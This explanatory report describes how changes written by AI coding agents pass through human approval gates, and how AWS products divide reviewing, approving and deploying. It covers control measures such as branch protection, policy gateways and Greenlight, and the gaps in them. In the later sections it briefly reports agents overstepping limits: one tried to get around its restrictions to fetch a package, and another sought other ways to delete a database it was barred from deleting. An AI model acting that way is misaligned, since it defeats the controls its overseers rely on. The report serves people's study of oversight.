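# Human approval of code that AI agents write, merge and deploy

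## How a code change reaches users and where a person can stop it

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and writes and tests software changes on its own over many steps. Before a change reaches users, someone has to accept it into the version of the program that the whole team shares (merge it) and install that version on the machines customers use (deploy it). When a person writes the code, a colleague usually reviews it first. When agents write it, a company has to decide whether a person should still approve every change, or whether fixed rules and other AI systems can do some of the approving.

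Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, as The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of its merged code. These are the companies' own counts, and both companies sell models that write code. Anthropic has since claimed, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" in September 2026. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Other firms are well behind. In a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, agents were responsible for 10.8% of merge requests as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume,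 not software releases*.

### From an edit to a running product

A team keeps the text files that make up a program in a repository, a shared store with a complete history, on a server run by a company such as GitHub or GitLab. The official version is called the main branch. A programmer or an agent works on a separate copy, also called a branch, instead of editing the main branch directly. They save their work to that copy in steps called commits.

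When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request (a "merge request" on GitLab), which proposes a change to the shared code base for review before anyone accepts it. The page shows the "diff", which lists the lines that the change removes and adds. On GitHub, agents opened more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, as Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

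Opening a pull request usually starts automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare what it does with what it should do. Scanners may also check for passwords left in the code or components with known security holes. The results appear on the pull request as passes and failures. Passing the tests means only that the code behaved correctly in the cases the tests cover.

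Merging is accepting the pull request into the main version of the code. The change doesn't reach users until deployment, which puts a version of the software into production, the machines that serve users. A series of automatic jobs, called the pipeline, builds the program and copies it to those machines, often after trying it in a test environment.

Many teams then use a staged rollout, in which they release the new version to a small share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, and watch for errors. They increase the share until everyone has the new version, or restore the old one if something goes wrong.

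The time between merge and deployment varies widely. Some teams collect a week of merged changes and release them together when a person decides to. Others practise continuous deployment, in which every merged change that passes the automated checks goes to production without a further human decision.

### Five gates

An approval gate is a point where a change cannot proceed until a named person or a rule allows it. This route has five: the agent's request to run a command, the review of the pull request, the merge, the deployment, and the decision to widen or undo the rollout. The approver sees something different at each gate. A gate may be enforced only by a prompt in the developer's own tool, or by a rule on a server, which an agent cannot change without administrator's rights.

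A person can first stop a change at the command prompt, while the agent is still working. To make a change, an agent takes actions such as running tests, deleting a file or querying a database. In GitLab's chat and editor tools, the developer sees a card with the proposed action and must approve or reject it, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an undated help page. The customer can instead let a given action run without approval, or block it. GitLab does not enforce these settings for agents that run unattended as pipeline jobs.

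In Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud business AWS, a single setting removes this kind of approval prompt from every tool call. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls, warns customers against using that setting. Kiro keeps its settings in project files, next to the code that the agent edits, and AWS advises customers to review the relevant file as they would their access policies.

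At the pull request, the reviewer sees the diff, the test results and any comments from colleagues, and either approves the change or asks for revisions. This decision is only advisory unless the repository uses branch protection, a set of rules on the code-hosting server that block a merge until the change meets certain conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches*, as it stood in July 2026, lists a fixed number of approving reviews as one possible condition. These can come from anyone with permission to write to the repository or, if the team prefers, from the designated owner of the changed files. An agent that tries to merge without the required reviews gets an error message.

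A team has to switch this on. Since November 2021, GitHub customers have been able to require pull requests without requiring review. *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (GitHub, 2021) recommends this option to teams that want the record or the tests without requiring human approval. If an agent adds commits after a reviewer approves, the approval stands unless the team has chosen the setting that cancels it. Another setting requires the latest commits to be approved by someone other than whoever pushed them. That setting compares accounts, so it does not by itself distinguish an independent check from a developer approving their own agent's work with little scrutiny.

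Merging a pull request looks like a formality. The person merging it sees which conditions it has met and a merge button. GitHub blocks the merge until every required check is successful, skipped or neutral. A team can also set a pull request to merge automatically once all the conditions hold, without anyone pressing the button. Whoever gives the last approving review then also makes the decision to merge.

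The server rule is much stronger than a prompt, but it has gaps. By default, GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection, and an agent that works through an administrator's account would inherit the exemption. AWS recommends that agents connect to outside systems with a separate credential that has narrow rights, rather than the developer's own. Any person or program with write permission can also mark a check as passed, unless the team has named the one application whose result counts. The server rule is therefore one "that the agent cannot change" only if the team also chooses sensibly what the agent may log in as.

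For deployment, GitHub and GitLab both let a team protect an "environment", such as production. On GitHub, a team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers, and any one of them can release the deployment job (GitHub, *Deployments and environments*, June 2026). The reviewer opens a notification and chooses "Approve and deploy" or "Reject" (GitHub, *Reviewing deployments*). Until a reviewer approves the job, it can't access the secrets stored with the environment. If these include the production passwords, the job doesn't have the passwords it needs to log in to production.

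GitLab's *Deployment approvals* (November 2026) describes a stricter process than GitHub's in two respects. The person who started the pipeline cannot approve the deployment unless the team allows it, whereas on GitHub that restriction is optional. On GitLab, a person must also run the job by hand after approval. By default, GitHub administrators can override the gate by clicking a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". The gate also covers only jobs that name the protected environment, so it does not stop a deployment made another way, such as by a command typed on a laptop that holds the production password.

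The rollout decision varies the most of the five. The person typically sees graphs of errors, response times and perhaps failed orders for users with and without the new version. GitHub's deployment rules have no separate gate for this decision, but a team could build one by making each stage its own environment, with its own reviewer or a wait of one minute to 30 days. Monitoring services such as Datadog can give the approval automatically, through a feature that was still in public preview in June 2026. Otherwise, the team uses whatever gate its rollout tool provides.

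Undoing a release differs from every other decision here because users are already encountering the fault, so waiting for approval does harm. It makes sense to let software act first. AWS's pipeline service, for example, can halt or roll back a stage when a step in it fails, depending on a setting the customer chose beforehand.

### Which agent stands at which gate

Coding agents do the work up to the pull request. A review agent comments on or grades a change but cannot accept it. Anthropic uses Claude in roughly this role to check its own code for bugs and security flaws before a change can merge. An approval agent can give an approval that counts towards the conditions for a merge. A deployment agent itself decides to put a change into production and does so. Most products on sale in 2026 do not fill either of these last two roles.

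The same model could fill any of the four roles, since the roles differ in their permissions, and a customer can move an agent from one role to another without noticing. For example, a team might use ordinary GitHub settings to require pull requests but no human review, make the review agent's verdict a required check, and turn on automatic merging. Together, these settings turn the review agent into an approval agent, because its pass is all a pull request then needs to merge.

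A human in the loop approves each action or change before it takes effect, while a human on the loop sets limits and watches as the agent acts within them without asking for approval. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) similarly distinguishes interactive work, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, from unattended work, where review has to come either through limits set beforehand or through a record that someone inspects afterwards.

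Both phrases describe a person's role at a particular step rather than a whole company. A developer can be on the loop while an agent runs any command in a sealed-off test machine, and branch protection can still keep a colleague in the loop at the merge. AWS recommends human approval after the security scans and again before production, with automated checks for much of the rest.

### One changed number, two teams

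In an invented example, an online shop's program sends a request to the bank when a customer pays. If the bank doesn't answer within 30 seconds, a limit called the timeout, the program gives up and shows an error. Customers complain that the page hangs whenever the bank is down, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent changes one line, cutting the timeout from 30 seconds to 5. All the tests pass because they use a stand-in for the bank that answers immediately. But the real bank takes longer than five seconds on one payment in fifty, so those customers will now see an error, possibly after the bank has taken their money.

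The first team deploys by hand every Thursday. On Monday the reviewer sees that a 30 has been changed to a 5 and that the tests passed, and approves the change. It merges but can't affect customers before Thursday's deployment, so someone who knows the bank's habits has three days to notice it. A release manager must then approve and start the deployment, and she can refuse. It is hard to say how much her approval adds, because she is looking at a week of changes, perhaps sixty, and a single altered number doesn't stand out.

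She then sends the new version to one customer in a hundred. If the shop takes 10,000 payments a day, 100 of them now use the new setting and about two fail, which is easy to mistake for bad luck. When she raises the share to one customer in ten, about 20 payments fail a day, which should begin to show on the graph, and she restores the old version. A full release would have caused about 200 failures a day.

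The second team practises continuous deployment. The process is the same until the reviewer approves the change on Monday morning. Then the pull request merges automatically, the pipeline runs, and the five-second limit is live a quarter of an hour later. If the team uses a staged rollout, software widens it as long as the error count stays under a threshold that somebody chose months ago. A person may be watching and can step in, but no later step waits for anyone's consent, so the reviewer who was asked about a line of code has in effect authorised a release.

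If an approval agent replaces the reviewer, the first team's release manager still decides on Thursday, but the second team has no human decision between the developer's original request and the customer's failed payment. The second team's agent has no production password and cannot start a deployment directly, but each approval it gives triggers one. It therefore does most of what a deployment agent would do. A deployment agent could also choose when to deploy, set the pace of the rollout and decide when to roll back, but even without those powers, software already makes the decision that exposes customers to the change. A vendor's assurance that its agent can approve merges but cannot deploy is therefore useful to the first team but much less so to the second.

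## The case for agents that propose and people who merge

The most cautious policy for agent-written code is to have a person approve every change. An AI system may write, test and comment on a change, but a developer merges it and someone on the team decides when it goes live. AWS has built most of its agents for software teams this way, though it has relaxed this division of work in some cases.

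### The agents of December 2025

According to Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build* (2025), three agents that AWS announced in preview can work for hours or days without constant intervention. The Kiro autonomous agent writes code. AWS Security Agent looks for security flaws in designs, pull requests and finished applications, and suggests fixes. AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in running systems.

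A developer can assign the Kiro agent a task from the team's backlog on GitHub. The agent works out how to do it, sometimes across several repositories, and returns proposed edits and pull requests, "so you stay in control of what gets incorporated", as Amazon put it.

The technology news site The Register asked AWS how it would prevent disasters such as the wiped databases other coding tools had caused. A spokesperson said the Kiro agent submits pull requests for review and doesn't merge changes without developer oversight, according to ThreatCluster's repost of the report, *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*. AWS also recommended that customers protect all their branches and not let the agent push directly to sensitive ones.

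The first piece of advice depends on the second. A push sends commits straight to a branch, so an agent that can push to the main branch can add its work there without a pull request for anyone to review. AWS's assurance therefore covers only the agent's normal way of working, and the customer has to enforce it with branch protection. "Developer oversight" is also a loose phrase. It would cover a developer who reads every line, and arguably one who only turned on automatic merging.

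In its first version, DevOps Agent read monitoring data, code and deployment records to find the cause of an incident, then recommended a repair. AWS advised customers at the time to grant it read-only permissions. Amazon estimated that the agent had identified the root cause in more than 86% of thousands of internal escalations. AWS did not tell The Register what happened in the rest. If the agent reported that it had found nothing, an engineer carried on looking, but a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer, especially if the agent can act on it.

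### How the release review works

AWS (2026) announced a preview of "release management" on 17 June 2026, moving the same agent from incidents to proposed changes. The preview includes a release readiness review of each change and a separate testing service.

The customer first connects its repositories on GitHub or GitLab. The agent takes one to two hours to index them, according to AWS's *Release management*, and builds a map of which programs depend on which. The customer can also write its own standards in plain English, such as a rule that all stored customer data must be encrypted, and specify which violations block a change and which only produce a warning. If the customer writes no standards, the agent applies general best practices.

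The agent reviews code when someone opens or updates a pull request, or when a developer asks for a review in a chat window. Developers can also request a review from inside Kiro or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before committing anything. According to *What's new*, AWS's change log for the agent, public repositories get no automatic reviews, so their developers have to request them.

The agent then compares the change with the customer's standards and looks for other programs that the change would break. If the change alters cloud settings written in CloudFormation, AWS's format for describing them, the agent also checks who would gain access to what.

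According to AWS's announcement, the agent then builds the software in an isolated environment that AWS manages and tries a few typical user journeys. This trial run should catch a program that won't build or start, but probably not the shortened payment timeout in the online shop, because the shop works until a real bank takes six seconds to answer.

The review produces a report that begins with a recommended action. At launch, AWS listed three possible actions: BLOCK, Proceed with Caution and Safe to Release. On 25 September it corrected its documentation to match the values that the reports actually use: BLOCK, Deploy with Caution, Standard Deployment, Request Permissions and Insufficient Data. Judging by their names, the last two cover changes that the agent can't assess because it lacks access or information. The corrected list also drops the word "safe", and "Standard Deployment" is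 a weaker assurance than "Safe to Release".

Below the recommendation, the report lists the agent's evidence, the problems by severity, suggested fixes and the changed files. Developers see the findings in the AWS console and as comments on the pull request. AWS doesn't explain in its announcement or in the documentation's overview whether BLOCK prevents a merge by itself. A GitHub comment doesn't prevent one, so to make the verdict binding a team would need a required check that depends on it or a reviewer who acts on it.

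An example from AWS shows how much the developer still decides. A change to an online shop's checkout page adds a new tax calculation, and the agent objects that the calculation has no feature flag, a switch that lets a team turn on new code for some users without redeploying. The agent recommends adding a flag and trying the calculation first on internal test accounts, then on 5% of real traffic. The developer can follow the plan, change it, or record a reason for going ahead without a flag. The agent has drafted a rollout decision, which belongs to the last of the five gates, while the change is still at the second.

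The other half of the preview, release testing, needs a running copy of the application in an environment that the customer provides and keeps similar to production. The agent works out what the change should do, writes tests for that change and runs them against the copy before the merge. Reviewers receive logs, measurements and a summary. Release testing is more likely to expose the timeout, if the shop's test environment connects to a stand-in for the bank that is sometimes as slow as the bank. It can also run as a stage in a GitHub or GitLab pipeline, where a team could require it to pass before anyone merges.

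Neither half of release management merges or deploys code. AWS describes release management as a layer of validation between writing code and deploying it, and its change log from May to 29 October 2026 lists no feature for merging or deploying.

### From recommending to acting

The log does record that on 25 August, less than nine months after advising read-only access for DevOps Agent, AWS introduced "directed actions". These are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform on the customer's systems. Read-only actions are available by default, but those that create or modify something are off until the customer enables them.

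In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026), an engineer who tried the feature that week, describes breaking a demonstration system and asking the agent to repair it. Takayama first gave the agent a role, which limits what it can ever do in the account, and then switched on agent actions. The agent asks an operator to approve each change and, once it is approved, receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation.

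The first repair failed because the agent planned to restore a missing firewall rule, which wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. The system blocked the operation even though the role allowed it. In a second scenario, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route and the application recovered. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, the agent refuses to delete resources even with the operator's approval, because operators should do that themselves with their own credentials.

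The ready-made permissions in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) exclude services that manage accounts and identities, but not services that deploy code. Whether the agent can deploy software also depends on AWS's shorter list of supported actions, which limits what it can do within those permissions. Even if that list includes deployment, the operator has to approve each action that changes anything, so the agent could only carry out a deployment that a person had already approved.

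AWS has gone further with Continuum, a security product it announced at its New York summit in 2026. Continuum sorts through reported vulnerabilities, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and proposes a fix, with an estimate of what else the fix might break. According to GeekWire, it begins in a supervised "learn mode", and customers can then grant it autonomy one category at a time. In those categories, it can apply its own fix and feed it into the customer's existing deployment pipeline.

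If the pipeline stops for a release manager, a person still decides whether to release the fix. In a company that practises continuous deployment, the fix could reach users without anyone having approved that particular change, and Continuum would be acting as a deployment agent. Neha Rungta, AWS's director of applied science, justified the speed by saying that AI can now combine several minor flaws into one critical attack, which used to take a skilled and determined person. Waiting for approval to fix a known security hole leaves it open to attack for longer, a risk that doesn't apply to most changes.

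### What re:Invent 2026 added

At the next re:Invent, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026, AWS made AWS Ops Agent, a successor to DevOps Agent, generally available. Swami Sivasubramanian, the vice president in charge of agentic AI, said that it can review changes before production and help investigate and resolve problems, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). His description does not include making the final decision to merge or deploy.

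A new bug-finding tool, Project C2, also only proposes changes. It writes a formal description of what a program should do, uses mathematical reasoning to look for cases where the program would fail, and runs a test to confirm that each bug is real. It then suggests a fix for developers to implement (Wheatley, 2026, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*). AWS tried it on 22 open-source projects and found nearly 800 reproducible bugs, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026). One of the bugs could have charged customers twice for the same payment.

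AWS also introduced Shared Kiro Crew, a set of coding agents that a team shares. The team can give the crew standing duties such as reviewing code, updating software components and investigating alerts, according to CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection* (2026). The crew has its own identity and opens pull requests under its own name.

The new version of Amplify, AWS's hosting service for applications, was the announcement hardest to reconcile with human approval. AWS designed it for coding agents to operate, and it works with both Kiro and rival agents. One command sets up everything an application needs and takes it from code to production in less than a minute, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026). Bharadwaj Swaminathan, the technology chief of Mica AI, a start-up testing the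 service, said his agent now deploys changes in seconds instead of five to ten minutes.

Amplify gives a customer's coding agent a very direct route to production, but it isn't a deployment agent, because it doesn't decide whether a change should go live. The customer has to decide whether a person must approve changes first. AWS included private test environments, gradual rollout and a one-step way to undo a release, which limit the damage from a bad deployment without requiring a person to approve it beforehand.

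The table shows where each AWS product stood on the date given. A dash means that neither AWS nor the press reports attribute that function to the product.

| Product and date | Writes changes | Reviews changes | Approves | Merges | Deploys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro autonomous agent, December 2025 | Yes, as pull requests | — | — | Not without developer oversight | — | Amazon; ThreatCluster |
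| Security Agent, December 2025 | Suggests repairs | Yes, for security | — | — | — | Amazon |
| DevOps Agent, October 2026 | Recommends repairs | Yes, in preview | Gives a verdict only | — | — | AWS |
| Continuum, 2026 | Yes, security fixes | Tests reported flaws | — | — | Can send its fixes into a pipeline where the customer allows it | GeekWire |
| Ops Agent, December 2026 | Helps resolve problems | Yes | — | — | — | MarketBeat |
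| Project C2, December 2026 | Suggests fixes | Searches for bugs | — | — | — | Wheatley |
| Shared Kiro Crew, December 2026 | Yes, as pull requests | Yes, if the team assigns it | — | — | — | ENTER.CO; CIOL |
| Amplify (a hosting service), December 2026 | — | — | — | — | Yes, when a person or a coding agent gives the command | ENTER.CO |

AWS follows the rule for most of its agents, makes an exception for urgent security fixes, and sells products that let customers ignore the rule altogether. It is a single vendor, so its choices don't establish what the industry does.

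### What the person is for

The best argument for letting agents only propose changes is that their mistakes do less harm. If a review agent wrongly objects to a change, a developer loses a few minutes finding that out. If it misses a fault, the team is no worse off than it was without the agent, as long as the human reviewer looks just as hard as before. But a mistaken deployment can take a shop offline or charge its customers twice.

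A little arithmetic shows how far this argument reaches. Let *p* be the chance that a change has a serious fault after passing every automated check, *d* the chance that a human reviewer spots such a fault, *L* the loss if it reaches users, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On average, requiring a person's approval pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one change in a thousand has a fault that would cause a $100,000 outage, that reviewers catch half of these faults, and that a review costs $50. Each review then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $50, which is exactly what it costs. For a payment system where an outage costs $1 million, the average saving is $500, ten times the cost of the review, so there is a strong case for a reviewer. For an internal page whose failure would cost $2,000, the average saving is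 only $1, far less than the review costs.

So the argument is strong for some changes and weak for others, but a blanket rule treats them all alike. The argument also weakens as a team gets better at undoing releases, since a staged rollout that catches a fault when it has reached only one customer in a hundred reduces *L*. To justify requiring a person at every merge, one has to add that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are dangerous. The payment timeout change, for example, altered one number and looked like the $1 kind.

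Even a low error rate can add up over a long run. At re:Invent 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 repetitions leaves a success rate of about 35%, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. The chance of completing all 1,000 without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or nearly 37%, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. But coding agents do rerun failed tests and repair their own work, and Garman was talking about agents in general, with examples such as moving money. Still, the calculation shows why a person might want to look at the end product of a long run even when each step is very reliable.

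The vendor also doesn't know the customer's business. AWS acknowledges this in the design of its review, which uses general best practices until the customer writes down its own. The agent can map which programs call which, but it can't learn from a repository that one bank is slow on one payment in fifty, that the finance department closes its books on Friday, or that an important client still uses a feature everyone else has abandoned. A customer could add all of this to its written standards, which would improve the review. But people tend to discover which facts they needed to write down after something has gone wrong, and a colleague who happens to remember that the bank is sometimes slow can help before then.

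This argument mostly supports having reviewers who know the business. A developer who joined last week may know less about the bank than an agent that has indexed the company's code and past incidents.

Third, someone has to answer for the change. Martin Beeby, an AWS developer advocate, told the re:Invent audience that developers remain responsible for the results while agents build the software. When an operator approves a directed action, AWS attributes both the approval and the action to that operator in CloudTrail, its audit log. After an outage, colleagues can find out who approved the change and ask what they thought it would do. Knowing that this may happen gives the approver a reason to read carefully.

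However, a developer who approves sixty agent-written changes a day will be responsible on paper, with their name in the log, but will have had no realistic chance of understanding the changes. An agent with its own account creates another problem, because GitHub checks for a second approver only by comparing accounts. If Shared Kiro Crew opens the pull request under its own name, the developer who asked for the work could count as the independent second person.

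### Stated reasons and inferred ones

AWS says it limits its agents so that customers control what the Kiro agent adds to their code and operators delete resources themselves. It also bars DevOps Agent from altering its own permission boundaries, since an agent shouldn't be able to loosen its own controls. Garman gave a broader reason when he said that customers commonly name lack of trust as what keeps them from putting agents into production. His remedy was AWS Greenlight rather than more human approval. The service, which is in preview, blocks agent actions that break rules the customer has approved, as described in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

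Rungta described an experiment with Continuum in which an agent trying to complete a build attempted to get around its restrictions to obtain a software package. This is some evidence for placing limits outside the agent, such as a merge rule on a server, whether or not that rule requires a person's approval.

AWS does not say in any of these announcements or documents that it is withholding a deployment agent, or explain why. The often-repeated idea that AWS leaves the final decision to merge or deploy to people is GeekWire's wording, from its article on the New York summit. It fits what DevOps Agent does, but it goes too far as a statement of company policy, because the same article describes Continuum sending its own fixes into a pipeline.

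Observers can suggest motives for AWS's choice. One is caution after a bad experience. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) drew a lesson about access controls from an outage of AWS's Cost Explorer that followed changes by Kiro. Another plausible motive is liability, because a vendor is in a better position after an outage if its agent recommended the release than if its agent ordered it, but this is a guess about AWS's thinking.

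The gap in AWS's range may have less to do with safety than with what customers already own. Many have pipelines that deploy whatever someone merges, so a separate deployment agent would add little for them, and AWS has more reason to sell help with the decision before the merge. Amplify supports this explanation, because a company that thought agents unfit to deploy would be unlikely to build them a one-command route to production.

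### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

The obvious objection is that people can't keep up. In promoting its review agent, AWS says that pull requests have multiplied faster than teams can review and test them, that finished work waits in queues, and that reviewers under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. An Amazon engineer who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026) said of people who rely on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one engineer's impression, but if it is even partly right, *d* in the formula above is falling while *c* stays about the same, and approval becomes a formality that delays the code.

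AWS's reply is to give the tedious part of reviewing to agents as well. Deepak Singh, the vice president who leads the Kiro team, told GeekWire that people have more code to check and maintain as AI writes it faster, which he called a good problem but a real one. Agents should therefore do that background work with minimal human intervention. The reviewer then starts with a list of affected programs, test results and the agent's verdict instead of just a diff, and spends the time on whatever the agent couldn't settle.

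This help with reviewing preserves the human decision only as long as the time per review falls as fast as output rises. If five reviewers can each handle eight changes a day, or 40 in total, and agents produce 60, the queue grows by 20 a day and reaches 200 after two working weeks. If the agent's report cuts the time per review by a third, the team can handle 60 and the queue stops growing. It starts growing again once the coding agents produce 90.

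The report may also change how people review. A reviewer with 40 pull requests waiting will be tempted to read the one marked BLOCK and approve everything marked Standard Deployment without opening it. In practice the agent has made the decision on those changes, even though a person approved them. AWS argues that models increasingly catch faults that hurried people miss, so the outcome might be better. But then safety no longer depends on the human approval, and it is hard to see why the team should wait for it.

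AWS gave some figures on speed at re:Invent, where Beeby said Amazon had studied its own teams. Those that changed their working habits slowed down at first, he said, then reached a median fourfold improvement, and dozens of teams released code at least ten times faster than in 2025. He gave no further details in the keynote. The figures don't show whether people reviewed every merge carefully or hardly reviewed any, and they don't measure faults.

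A tougher defense of human merging is that a team that can't understand changes as fast as its agents write them should have the agents write fewer. Companies that sell coding agents have little reason to make this argument. On this view, the queue is a useful warning that the team is about to put software into production that nobody on it can explain. But having the agents write fewer changes gives up much of the speed for which the team's company bought them. Teams that won't accept that need another way to shorten the queue, such as letting an agent approve routine changes, which Anthropic's Claude Ship has been able to do in beta since November 2026.

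## The case for people who set limits instead of approving each step

Another way to relieve reviewers is to have them set an agent's limits beforehand instead of approving each step, which is known as putting them on the loop. Several senior people at Amazon argue for this, partly because they think repeated approval makes people careless.

### Why people stop reading the requests

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

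Brandwine's explanation is normalization of deviance, a subject he has lectured on since at least 2017. People in an organisation take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. His example is the alarms in an emergency room. On their first day, a nurse responds to every alarm. Over the following weeks, each false alarm makes the next easier to ignore, without anyone deciding to ignore them, and eventually the staff miss a real emergency.

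An agent's permission requests are much like those alarms. Most are for harmless things such as running the tests or reading a file, so usually nothing goes wrong when a developer clicks "approve" without looking. In December 2026, Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that a person who has to approve every step may eventually develop review fatigue and approve without checking.

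Psychologists distinguish two problems that could apply here. In a vigilance decrement, attention fades during a long watch for something rare. In automation bias, a person accepts a machine's output because the machine is usually right. Shorter shifts might help with the first but would do little for an alert developer who trusts the agent.

Neither Brandwine nor Sivasubramanian gave measurements of either effect in developers who supervise coding agents. Both work for a company that sells the alternative. The Next Web presents Google and Microsoft as agreeing with Amazon, but the Google executive it quotes, Francis deSouza, was talking about defending networks against attack, where a delay of minutes can do harm. The claim that approvers get worse is plausible, but how much worse and how quickly is still unknown.

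### What 200 requests a day would do

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer receives 200 permission requests a day and one in 500 would do harm. That makes 100 harmful requests in a working year of 250 days. A developer who catches 90% of them lets ten through in a year, about one every five weeks. If the catch rate falls to 40%, 60 get through, about one every four working days.

The same figures show how the habit could form. If harmful requests arrive at random, a developer who approves all 200 of a day's requests without reading them will approve nothing harmful on about 67% of days. On those days, carelessness does no harm and saves more than an hour, assuming each request takes 20 seconds to read.

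A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the developer had stopped paying attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of these requests. If neither reviewer rejected harmless requests, the one with the 90% catch rate would refuse something about every three days and the one with the 40% rate about every six, so a manager would need months of logs to tell them apart. A company could measure the catch rate directly by planting harmful requests that the agent can't carry out and counting how many the developer refuses.

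### Garman's rule and the agent's own identity

Setting limits begins with an agent's permissions. On 23 November 2026 Matt Garman of AWS wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and in many cases far fewer, Hindustan Times reported. He was arguing against treating a "kill switch" as the main protection against rogue agents. He wrote that drivers rely on the way engineers have designed the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension for everyday safety, not on the emergency brake.

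Garman's rule limits an agent to its operator's permissions, so if a developer can merge pull requests, the rule allows the developer's agent to merge them too. Most of the protection therefore comes from giving the agent narrower permissions than its operator has, which Garman expects many jobs to require. The customer has to work out which permissions each job needs.

AWS announced IAM for Agents, an identity and access management service, at re:Invent on 1 December. It gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explained that an agent without such an identity often works with an employee's permissions.

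Amazon already gives agents their own identities internally, according to Brandwine. Its logs record that an agent did something on Eric's behalf, rather than that Eric did it. That makes it easier to find out what happened, and a company can withdraw one agent's access without locking out its operator. But an identity doesn't limit an agent until someone writes the rules that apply to it.

### Limits outside the agent

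Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, also describes AWS's approach as keeping people "on the loop". He said in Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* that managers define what agents may do and which data they may reach. He had described the technical side in January in *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), where he wrote that the right way to control an agent's actions is to put it in a box. The box is a layer outside the agent that controls which tools it can use and what it can do with them, and that always gives the same answer to the same request.

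Brooker wants the controls outside the agent because agents are useful for finding ways around obstacles, and the same ability can take them around an instruction. In Brandwine's example, an agent that has to upgrade a database may settle on deleting it and creating a new one. If someone tells the agent that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to delete it.

Brandwine said that at Amazon it helped to tell the agent why it couldn't take the action and to instruct it not to disrupt production. He said this produced "dramatically better results" but gave no figures. Brooker also thinks good prompts are valuable, mainly because they help agents finish their work, but he doesn't think they are enough for safety. The two positions are reasonably compatible, since an explanation can reduce how often an agent tries something dangerous, while the box around the agent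 limits the damage when it tries anyway.

In the version Brooker describes, the agent runs in an isolated environment in AWS's cloud. The environment lets it send network traffic only to a gateway, a program that every request to use a tool must pass through. An agent on a developer's laptop needs a different arrangement, because the laptop may have other ways to reach production.

### How a rule decides on one action

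Brooker's sample rule is for an agent that pays refunds to customers. Suppose the agent asks to use the refund tool to pay 450. The gateway checks that the request comes from the account named "refund-agent", is for the refund tool and has come to the right gateway. It then checks that the amount is below 500. All the conditions hold, so the payment goes ahead.

If the agent asks for 500, the last condition fails. No other rule permits the payment, so the gateway refuses it. It does this regardless of the agent's reasoning, whether a customer tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an email or the agent has a good reason to pay. Amazon said in December 2025, when it launched the policy feature that Brooker uses, that such checks take milliseconds.

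The rule covers only the conditions written into it. It would allow a refund of 450 on an order that cost 30, and ten such refunds on the same order. Brooker also describes a better policy, which limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund. But to enforce that policy, the gateway needs reliable information about the order as well as the amount in the request.

AWS's newer service, Greenlight, helps customers write such rules and looks for gaps between them. By default it denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations, and the team decides which to allow. A language model then drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, according to Help Net Security. Before people accept a proposed change, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight installs the approved rules outside the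 agent's software, where the agent cannot change them.

Greenlight also uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to a whole set of rules at once. An ordinary test tries the cases a developer thought of, while automated reasoning looks for any combination of tool calls that would break a rule. If it finds one, it shows it to the team as a counterexample. Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, said in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that if none exists, the result is a proof that the agent stays within its limits.

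An invented case shows how automated reasoning can help with coding agents. A team forbids its agent to deploy software but lets it start pipeline jobs, one of which deploys whatever is on the main branch. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent deploy. Automated reasoning should find this route if the team's description of its system includes the fact that the job deploys. If the description leaves that out, the proof can succeed even though the agent can still put code into production.

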